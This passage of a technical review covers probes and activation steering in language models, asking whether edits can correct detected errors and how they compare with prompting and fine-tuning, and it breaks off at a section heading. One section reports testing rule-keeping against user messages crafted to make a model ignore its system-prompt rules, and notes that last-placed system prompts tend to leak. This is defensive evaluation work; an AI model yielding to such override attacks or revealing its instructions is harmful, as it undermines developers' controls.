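If probes waste weight on directions with little capacity, one remedy is to keep them away from those directions during training. Shafran and Geva call the result a causal probe and build it in three steps:

1. For each training example, compute the matrix G = JᵀFJ, where F describes how the token probabilities respond to changes in the logits. The capacity of a direction v is then √(vᵀGv).
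2. Average these matrices over the examples and over the current and next seven output positions, and keep the 128 directions with the most capacity.
3. Train an ordinary logistic-regression probe, projecting its weights back onto those 128 directions after every update.

The probes were tested by using them to steer continuations of 16 neutral openings. Another language model graded each text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two grades. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes raised the median score by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Most of the gain came from clearer expression of the concept, and fluency changed little. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

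Most of the gap between detecting and steering is avoidable, at least for concepts that show up in particular words. But causal probes often only matched the difference of means, which needs no derivatives or training. The main advantage of causal probes is that one direction can both detect a concept well and edit it reasonably well, which would be useful for gating.

The formula can also help choose where to apply an edit. Before each new token, Shafran and Geva predicted the effect of editing every earlier position and edited only the top quarter. This beat editing the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. The direction stayed fixed, and only where it was applied changed with the text. However, the method has to compute new derivatives for every token, which gives up much of the computational saving that makes a fixed edit attractive.

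## Whether an edit can correct errors that a probe detects

A better steering direction makes it easier to change a model's behaviour, but to correct errors, an edit has to turn wrong answers into right ones without spoiling answers that were already right. Several studies from 2026 counted how many answers edits fixed and how many they spoiled. Most found that edits fixed few errors or spoiled about as many answers as they fixed, though some of these failures are weaker evidence against editing than they first appear.

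### A medical test with 400 cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested edits to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Steerling-8B, the model for which Guide Labs claims large safety gains from editing. The task was medical triage, or deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 vignettes (short patient messages and notes), of which 144 described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 were harmless.

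A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this measure, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, separated hazardous from harmless vignettes with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers describe the 53-point difference between this AUROC, scaled to 100, and Qwen's detection rate as a gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior.

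### How much of the gap is knowledge

The 53-point gap is the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, and only the detection rate depends on how readily a model flags a problem. Accuracy is easier to compare. The probe classified 96% of the vignettes correctly and Qwen's replies classified 70% correctly, a gap of 26 points.

The phrase search also overlooked many adequate replies. The prompt said that a care coordinator was asking, so Qwen often recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider, but the program looked for phrases like "call your doctor". Refining the program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. Qwen had therefore pointed out about half of the 79 apparently missed hazards in words that the original search didn't cover.

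The probe's score has a problem of its own. A physician on the team wrote half of the vignettes, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physician's half contained 132 hazards and 68 harmless cases, and the real half contained 12 and 188. A classifier could do well just by recognising which half a text came from. Calling every physician-written vignette hazardous would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen was, and would give an AUROC of

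(132/144)(188/256) + ½[(132/144)(68/256) + (12/144)(188/256)] ≈ 0.83.

The first term is the chance that a random hazard comes from the physician's half and a random harmless case comes from the real half. The second term gives a credit of 0.5 when both come from the same half, since their source doesn't distinguish them.

Basu and colleagues report the probe's AUROC only for the two halves together, so they do not rule out this shortcut, but it can't explain the whole score. Physicians wrote both cases in 24% of the possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 1.8% of all pairs wrongly. Even if all those mistakes fell among the physician-written pairs, the probe would have ranked roughly 92% of them correctly. For pairs of real messages, the same reasoning guarantees only about 70%, and with 12 real hazards, even an AUROC reported for the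 real messages alone would be uncertain.

The probe may also be responding mostly to vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, and it learned from the physicians' labels. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the words alone would show how much the model's later processing adds. The result is good evidence that Qwen's activations contain information relevant to danger, but weaker evidence that Qwen had identified a case as dangerous and then left that out of its response.

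### The four edits

Steerling-8B gives each of 33,732 concepts a strength between 0 and 1 and uses these strengths in producing its output. For each vignette, the researchers overwrote the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between detected and missed hazards, where possible of the same category. They made three edits to Qwen:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and clamped 20 features associated with hazards to the average strength those features had when Qwen detected a hazard.
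2. They steered at layer 22 with a difference of means (detected minus missed hazards). They call this activation patching, a name that usually means copying activations from one run into another.
3. They steered in the same way at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B concepts, set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
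| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Probe-guided vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Probe-guided vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the physician-written half. The best setting suppressed the hazard concepts, although one would expect strengthening them to help, and it did no better than suppressing random concepts. Almost all the concepts have strengths close to zero, so setting 20 random ones to exactly zero should barely affect the model, yet the results changed for 55 of 132 hazards. The researchers had generated their baseline replies by random sampling, and rerunning the model may have been enough to change many of them. If Steerling-8B had a one-in-three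 chance of detecting each hazard on every run, whatever the vignette, a rerun would correct about 28 misses and lose about 31 detections, which is very close to what the random control produced.

The sparse autoencoder result is hard to interpret for a different reason. This model had no pre-trained autoencoder, so the team trained a small one on 62,662 activations from the same 400 vignettes. On an average token, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active, which is far from sparse. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes at least a few replies, so a result of exactly zero could also mean the edit never took effect. Steering a behaviour known to respond would have shown whether the edit was working.

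The probe-guided vector is the only edit with some evidence of a real effect. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction. At strength 5 it corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while the random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, a net loss of 6. At strength 10 the vector corrected 19 and lost 4, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength.

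Even that result is optimistic, because the researchers built the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also do not report how often the edited model raised false alarms on the 256 harmless vignettes, which matters because an edit that just made Qwen recommend urgent care more often would also correct some missed hazards. At its best, the edit raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, while the refined phrase search found 105 without any edit.

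The study's title states that these methods cannot correct language model errors, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Two of the four edits were poor tests, and the other two produced modest gains that might not generalize to new cases.

### Two more null results

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether an edit could correct hallucinations in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and computed the difference between its mean activations for right and wrong answers. They added this difference at the last token of the prompt, in one layer, at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

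The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. The probe's one advantage was that it could flag a likely error before the model had written anything.

A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising, because almost any disturbance to a model corrects a few wrong answers. The rate stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, which one would expect to produce some corrections without any edit. Roy and colleagues report no random-direction control, which might have shown whether the edit was affecting the answers. They accept that steering a single position in a single layer may have been badly tuned, so their result is stronger evidence against that setup than against editing in general.

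Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied risk-taking after a loss, a choice that has no right answer. Gamblers tend to take more risk when they are down but still playing (a paper loss) than after they have settled up (a realized loss), a difference called the realization effect. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either still open or closed. The closed version scored higher along this direction in 91% of new pairs from the same collection.

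They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level between 1 and 5. The median change was zero for both answers at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "closed", but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed the other way. A direction that controlled risk-taking should have raised the wager when pushed one way and lowered it when pushed the other.

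The study checked whether the edit worked at all by asking the model to label each situation as paper or realized. The model chose "realized" 14% of the time without steering, 20% with a push towards "closed" and 12% with the opposite push. Steering therefore barely changed the model's judgement about the concept itself and, unsurprisingly, did not change the wagers. An edit at more layers or tokens might have done more. Separate tests of 25 models without steering also failed to reproduce the human pattern, so the model may have had no link between realization and risk for an edit to exploit.

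### Turning wrong answers into abstentions

Steering has been more successful at making models admit that they don't know. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, using the same three models as in their comparison of directions. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples, and they allowed "I don't know" throughout. This let them sort the wrong answers into groups:

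- An error was reachable if at least one of the five samples was correct.
- An error was uncertain if no sample was correct and at most two repeated the wrong answer.
- An error was confident if no sample was correct and at least four repeated it.

The steering direction was the difference of means between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. Because the models declined most questions, this direction mainly separated questions a model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. The table shows the results of steering towards "unknown", with the random direction set to cause the same side effects on neutral text as the steering direction.

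| Change after steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions | +44 points | +30 | +18 |
| The same, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors that became abstentions | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers that became abstentions | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Reachable errors that became correct | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| The same, random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

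The edit removed many uncertain errors and fairly few correct answers. It had little effect on confident errors, which users have most reason to fear. It also corrected very few answers, even where the model had produced the right one in another sample. In the three small groups of these reachable errors, it corrected about eight of 71, one of 33 and one of 35. A random direction did about as well. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the model had been nearly undecided between two answers in these cases, and that any edit could have changed its choice.

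They also tested gating with a probe, setting the threshold so that about 90% of correctly answered questions scored below it. They decided in advance that the gate would pass if it kept at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and cut the number of lost correct answers by at least half. They compared it with a gate that needs no access to activations and instead uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer.

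| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gate: benefit kept, cost incurred | 65%, 33% | 84%, 29% | 95%, 80% |
| Entropy gate: benefit kept, cost incurred | 90%, 46% | 76%, 43% | 98%, 80% |
| Extra abstentions on uncertain errors, probe gate | 29 points | 25 | 17 |
| Extra abstentions at the same cost, weaker edit without a gate | 25 points | 12 | 15 |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen and the entropy gate only in Llama. The Gemma result means little because the ungated edit lost only five correct answers there and the gated edit lost four. The last two rows are more encouraging for gating. A developer can also lose fewer correct answers by steering less, but in all three models the probe gate removed a larger number of uncertain errors than a weaker edit that lost the same number of correct answers. The advantage was large only in Qwen.

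### Shifting a tendency and supplying an answer

A single direction can encourage a model to abstain on every question because abstaining is always the same response, whereas the right answer differs from question to question. This difference explains much of the pattern in the results and is easiest to see at a model's last layer.

There, token y's score is g(y)·h, the dot product of its stored vector and the final activation. Suppose an edit adds αv to h. Ignoring a final rescaling step, the score of token a relative to token b changes by

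α(g(a) − g(b))·v.

The edit's effect does not depend on the question, so an edit that favours "8" over "7" does so in every sum. It can fix sums where the model wrote 7 instead of 8, but it also makes the model more likely to write 8 where the answer is 7. The same kind of edit can make "Unfortunately" more likely than "The" on every question, which may be what a developer wants.

*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic* tested both detection and correction on five-digit addition with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that got about 87% of the sums wrong. A probe at layer 4 perfectly separated the sums the model would get right from those it would get wrong (AUROC 1.0). Steering along directions built from the same contrast between right and wrong sums flipped at most 9.8% of the answers. A different edit, at the last layer, added the stored vector for the correct digit at each step. This fixed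 93% of the sums at a strength of 50 and all of them at a strength of 100.

The second edit is useless in practice, because choosing the right vector requires already knowing the answer. But it shows that the activations were easy to change. The probe's direction encoded whether the model was about to fail, but not which digit it should have written.

A fixed vector can do more when it is added earlier in the model, because later layers respond to it differently in each context. One vector can then lead to different correct answers if those layers can compute them, as they could in the locked models that ActFlow released. Inference-Time Intervention probably benefited similarly. Li and colleagues aimed it at mistakes where the model in some sense has the right answer, and a single shift away from repeating common beliefs could help with many TruthfulQA questions.

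Formatting is an even simpler case, because the edit has to change only how the model presents content that is already right. Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B always wrapped JSON, a standard data format, in unwanted code markers. Their edit removed the markers from every reply to 32 arithmetic questions and left all the answers correct, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

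Several other experiments have shifted abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steered three models that accept images, each at a single layer, and raised their abstention rates on one set of questions from 25% to 57%, from 16% to 50% and from 11% to 60%. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) instead reduced abstention, on unanswerable questions that five models had rightly declined. The share they declined fell from 100% to between 1% and 41%, depending on the model and the benchmark, while an edit along a random direction left it between 56% and 95%. The edit was very effective at reducing abstention, which made the models worse because they should have declined these questions. An edit that changes how often a model abstains also applies to questions where the change is wrong, so its value depends on how often the change is right.

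An edit that pushes the model towards refusing can count as a real correction when a question is about something that doesn't exist, because declining is then the right answer. When the question has an answer, such as who wrote a particular book, the edit only replaces a wrong answer with none, which can still be useful. A developer should report the two outcomes separately, because a benchmark that rewards both can make an edit look as if it had improved the model's knowledge.

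Changing how a model reasons can sometimes lead it to a right answer indirectly. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues in which steering a model to reflect on its reasoning improved its accuracy. The direction represented reflection, not correctness, and the improvement came from the extra reasoning. This suggests that a developer who wants better answers might do well to steer how a model works instead of its predicted accuracy.

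The distinction between tendencies and answers is useful but does not predict every result. Risk-taking is a tendency, but Walsh and Barkett's edit failed to change it. For an edit to change a tendency, the direction it uses must also influence that tendency.

### When the right answer is within reach

If edits fail because they can't supply answers, they should do better on questions that the model usually gets right. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on medical exam questions. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each question ten times with written reasoning, and focused on wrong answers to questions that the model got right at least six times out of ten, and so was clearly able to answer.

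A probe could tell these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 test questions. The settings included differences of means, probe weights, combinations of several directions and edits to several layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy. The main version changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4), so a small gain remains possible. Steering along the direction that separated correct answers from incorrect answers of any kind lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

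In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, the edits changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but under two kinds of edit the model lost at least twice as many right answers as it gained. The same code also successfully steered refusals. Because the edits did affect the model, this result is stronger evidence than the exact zeros in the hallucination and autoencoder experiments, where nobody showed that the edit was working.

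Liu offers two explanations. First, most of the direction for these errors overlapped with a general direction for correctness, so an edit may have disturbed the computation that produced right answers. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Second, the errors mostly arose while the model was reasoning, so a fixed vector computed from finished answers may have come too late or pushed the wrong way. The probe used the activation at the end of a finished answer. At the end of the prompt, its accuracy was only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

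A slightly better edit used a small neural network, which Liu trained to compute a different adjustment for each activation. This edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers wrong.

Intervening only on likely failures limits this kind of damage but doesn't guarantee that the corrections work. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used a probe to predict which reasoning would end in a wrong answer and intervened only there. One intervention, step injection, corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions that the probe had flagged. It also made 14 correct solutions wrong after the probe flagged them by mistake.

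On the medical questions, taking the majority answer from ten samples worked much better than editing, raising accuracy by 7.4 points. Majority voting was bound to fix the errors that Liu had selected, since the model usually answered those questions correctly, but the gain was measured on the whole test set. Using a correctness probe to choose among the ten samples raised accuracy by 5.3 points. With one sample per question, withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points. Sampling ten times requires ten times as much computation, while the probe adds almost none.

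## How edits compare with fine-tuning and prompting on the same tasks

Even when an edit works, fine-tuning or prompting may suit the task better. Ostermann and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Two benchmarks, AxBench (Wu and colleagues, January 2025) and SteerScope (October 2026), include all three.

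### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers, whatever the user asks. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from labels that a language model wrote for sparse autoencoder features.

For each concept, the model answers ten general instructions. GPT-4o-mini then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

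3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any rating is zero.

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user wants a pasta recipe. A good recipe that mentions the bridge in passing might be rated 1, 2 and 2, which gives a harmonic mean of 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A perfect recipe that doesn't mention the bridge is rated 0, 2 and 2, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. A reply that just repeats "bridge" also scores 0.

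The ratings are whole numbers, so the lowest score above zero is 1. A method that averages 0.1 must therefore have scored zero on at least 90% of its answers.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried the steering methods at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote one prompt per concept, with no further tuning.

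### Good detectors, poor steering

The table shows averages over the four layers. Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
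| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes detected concepts about as well as any method tested but steered the model worse than almost all the others. Similarly, picking the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Detection was also fairly easy here, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

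ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns a single vector w that serves as both probe and steering direction. During training it computes w·h from the hidden state h at every token, averages the largest values and adds w, scaled by that average, to the hidden state. Gradient descent adjusts w to make the example responses more probable, with a penalty that keeps w·h small at the tokens left out of the average. ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as a probe did and steered the model more than five times as well as the probe.

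LoReFT learns a slightly more complex change to the activations of some prompt tokens, at four layers. Wu and colleagues group it with the fine-tuning methods because it also learns from example responses. But it leaves every weight frozen, so the second-best method, behind prompting, is an edit.

Prompting scores rose from about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while LoRA scores did not improve. ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B (0.633 against 0.698) but well below it on Gemma-2-9B.

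### Better training for a single vector

AxBench also tested a plain steering vector learned by gradient descent, which averaged only 0.026, largely because of how it was trained. Training used one fixed strength, but the test applied the vector at others. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, drew a random strength at each training step and searched more widely for good settings. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.024 to 0.788, well above LoRA's original 0.602.

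They then changed what the vector learns from. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, y⁺ with the concept and y⁻ without it:

1. Add the vector at a random strength and compute Δ⁺ = β log p(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log p(y⁻)/|y⁻|, where |y| is a response's length in tokens. The weight β is larger when the unedited model finds y⁺ improbable.
2. Remove any positive component along the vector instead, and compute the matching quantity Δ⁻, which is high when the model prefers y⁻.
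3. Adjust the vector to minimise −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid.

Earlier preference methods for steering penalised the edited model for differing from the original. RePS drops that penalty because the original model would hardly ever give the wanted answers, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoRA, trained with RePS | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, trained with RePS |
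|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.793 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.631 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.633 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 0.950 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 0.982 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The Gemma-3 tests used 100 concepts and longer answers, so scores are comparable only within a row. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, RePS trailed prompting by 0.18, compared with 0.45 for ReFT-r1. Most of the improvement came from the better training procedure. The preference objective added about 0.10 there, but only 0.01 to 0.04 on the Gemma-3 models. The vector clearly beat LoRA on both Gemma-3 models, though the researchers say a longer search might have found better LoRA settings.

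In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector that outscored prompting on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They learned the vector's strength together with its direction and applied it to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. With 100 concepts, the vector scored 1.102, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

But the edited model was worse at other tasks. Qwen solved 97% of a set of grade-school math problems unedited, 93% with a steering prompt and 79% with the four-token vector. It solved 7% with a vector trained the same way but applied to every token. AxBench would not have detected most of this damage, because its relevance rating measures only whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is right.

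### Keeping a concept out when users push back

Reversing the sign of the same vector can suppress a concept. In the ordinary case, a prompt suppressed concepts better, scoring 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B against 1.031 for the RePS vector.

The ranking changed when Wu and colleagues tested RePS against user messages written to make the model ignore its rules. They used 20 rules of the kind developers put in system prompts. On Gemma-3-27B, a system prompt before the user's message scored 0.275, one after it scored 0.135, and the RePS vector scored 0.734. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 0.561, 0.320 and 0.952. Prompts were less effective on the larger models, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's instructions.

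A second attack filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. The vector did much better against this attack than a system prompt placed first, and about as well as one placed last. However, the model tends to reveal the developer's instructions when the system prompt is placed last.

Edits have an advantage over prompting because someone who can only send text cannot delete a vector. The attack tests did not include a fine-tuned model, so they do not show an advantage over retraining.

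### Choosing autoencoder features by what they do

AxBench's poor scores for sparse autoencoders drew two replies. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark used many features that detect something in the input but have little influence on the output. When they amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", Gemma repeatedly wrote "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". They therefore tested each feature on a neutral prompt and kept each one that raised the probability of the words it was supposed to promote.

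On Gemma-2-9B, features that passed the strictest filter scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for features at those layers. Some of the improvement didn't come from the filter, since Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails, so the filtered scores cover an easier set of concepts than LoRA's.

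In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with user-assigned tags, such as "baseball", from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They ran the forums' posts through Gemma-2-9B and matched features to the posts' tags. On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still worked better.

Their comparison has a similar weakness, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the new ones are simpler. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the originals, and LoRA might have too. The subtitle's claim that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines is therefore stronger than the result supports. Still, both replies give good reason to think that AxBench underrated autoencoder features by choosing and labelling them badly. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves regard feature steering as "controlled damage"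 to a model, and more useful for research than for products.

### SteerScope: effect against side effects

A method can score well on AxBench while making a model worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, which measures both how well a method steers and its side effects. It tests 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models, using 15 metrics. The methods are applied at layer 20, except those that work on several layers or on the weights. One metric scores how well answers express the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

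Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by expressing each change as a share of that metric's range and averaging across the 11 metrics. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, that counts as 0.2. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.2/11, or about 0.02. A large loss on one metric can therefore have little effect on the composite, and improvements on other metrics can cancel it.

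Any activation method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. This held for both models and hardly depended on weighting the metrics equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, this fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

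That does not make prompting better than every edit. Some edits have a stronger effect at a higher price, and the strongest of the main contenders is A-PSR. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed it after measuring how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. A-PSR imitates the prompt by replacing h with

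h + α ReLU(w·h + b) v

at every layer, so that a small probe w sets the strength for each token. Training fits w, b and v to responses that the model gave when prompted. Researchers can discard the responses where the prompt failed, which gives the edit a chance to outdo its teacher.

In SteerScope, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

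### Fine-tuning and other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested whether methods trained on English examples worked on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows gains over the unedited model, and the overall gain uses AxBench's harmonic mean. The last column divides the gain in the other languages by the gain in English. Full fine-tuning covers 13 concepts on the small model and 15 on the larger one, while the other methods cover 50.

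| Model | Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, other languages | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 100% |
| | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 92% |
| | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 92% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 68% |
| | Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 46% |
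| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 95% |
| | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 96% |
| | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 94% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 83% |
| | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 88% |

A-PSR and LoReFT had larger overall gains than LoRA and full fine-tuning on both models. On Gemma-2-9B, so did four other trained edits, including the RePS vector, which gained 0.88. On Gemma-2-2B, the RePS vector gained only 0.63, less than LoRA and full fine-tuning. The difference of means gained less than those two methods in every comparison.

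Retention can be high even when the gain is small. On Gemma-2-9B, the linear probe's gain was 23% larger in the other languages than in English, but it rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. For most methods, the concept carried over well but the answers got worse. LoRA on the larger model expressed concepts more strongly in the other languages, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.19 to 0.51. A change of language is a milder test than the stress tests and safety evaluations that other researchers have run.

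Trained edits also did well with little data. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR gained 0.91 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.32 for full fine-tuning, 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.09 for LoRA. Prompting, which needs no examples, gained 1.06.

Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths for most edits and picked the best using the evaluation data, which gave those edits an advantage in these comparisons. Prompting had only one attempt, so its good results are more convincing. LoRA also ran at only one strength, although developers can scale it, so the edits' lead over LoRA is a little less certain than it looks.

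### A trained edit is still training

The methods that compete with fine-tuning are also trained by gradient descent on example responses. They keep the model's weights frozen, so they are easy to adjust and remove, but they lose much of the simplicity that made editing attractive. A-PSR learns two vectors and a constant at each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, or about 300,000 numbers per concept. The LoRA correction in SteerScope learns about 123,000 numbers across four layers. Directions computed without such training, like the difference of means, take far less computation but perform far worse on this task.

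A possible compromise is to take a fixed direction d from a probe and train only how strongly to apply it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing the activation h with h + (c·h + b)d at every layer, where c and b are learned. The probe needs 50 to 200 labelled prompts, and c and b need about ten example responses.

The tests covered 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step reasoning and writing C++, on four models of up to 70 billion parameters. The edit matched or beat LoRA and a method related to LoReFT when all three used the same ten responses. LoRA was limited to rank 1, the smallest possible, and each task had only 50 test prompts. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a probe-guided edit can compete with light fine-tuning on tasks other than concept insertion.

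It is less clear that the edits work because of the probe. On several tasks, a random direction also worked once the strength of the edit could vary with the text, though usually not as well. A developer can also use the probe's direction to monitor the concept. The directions that LoRA learned detected concepts only slightly better than random ones.

### How far the benchmarks reach

AxBench and SteerScope give a model a higher score for bringing up a subject, whether or not it belongs in the answer. That task is more like enforcing a style or a house rule than correcting a mistake. The concepts are also often shallow, because the automatic labels tend to describe particular words. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an edit could fix wrong answers or make a model less sycophantic.

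Both benchmarks also depend on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In a check with five people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as their ratings correlated with each other (0.57). That is only moderate agreement, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge had given a concept rating of zero to some answers that were plainly about the right topic.

The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and it's still unclear how the methods compare at larger sizes. In the Gemma tests, prompting scored well above the RePS vector on models up to 27 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues' vector scored 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, while prompting scored about 1.07 on both.

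## Whether an edit holds on new inputs, and what else it changes

AxBench and SteerScope mostly report averages over many answers, and researchers usually choose an edit's strength using questions similar to the test questions. A developer who deploys an edit also needs to know whether it works on individual inputs, whether it still works when the prompt changes, and what else it changes unintentionally. Fine-tuning can fail in these ways too, so a failure counts against editing as a substitute for retraining only if retraining does better in the same situation. Few experiments have made that comparison.

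### Inputs that move the wrong way

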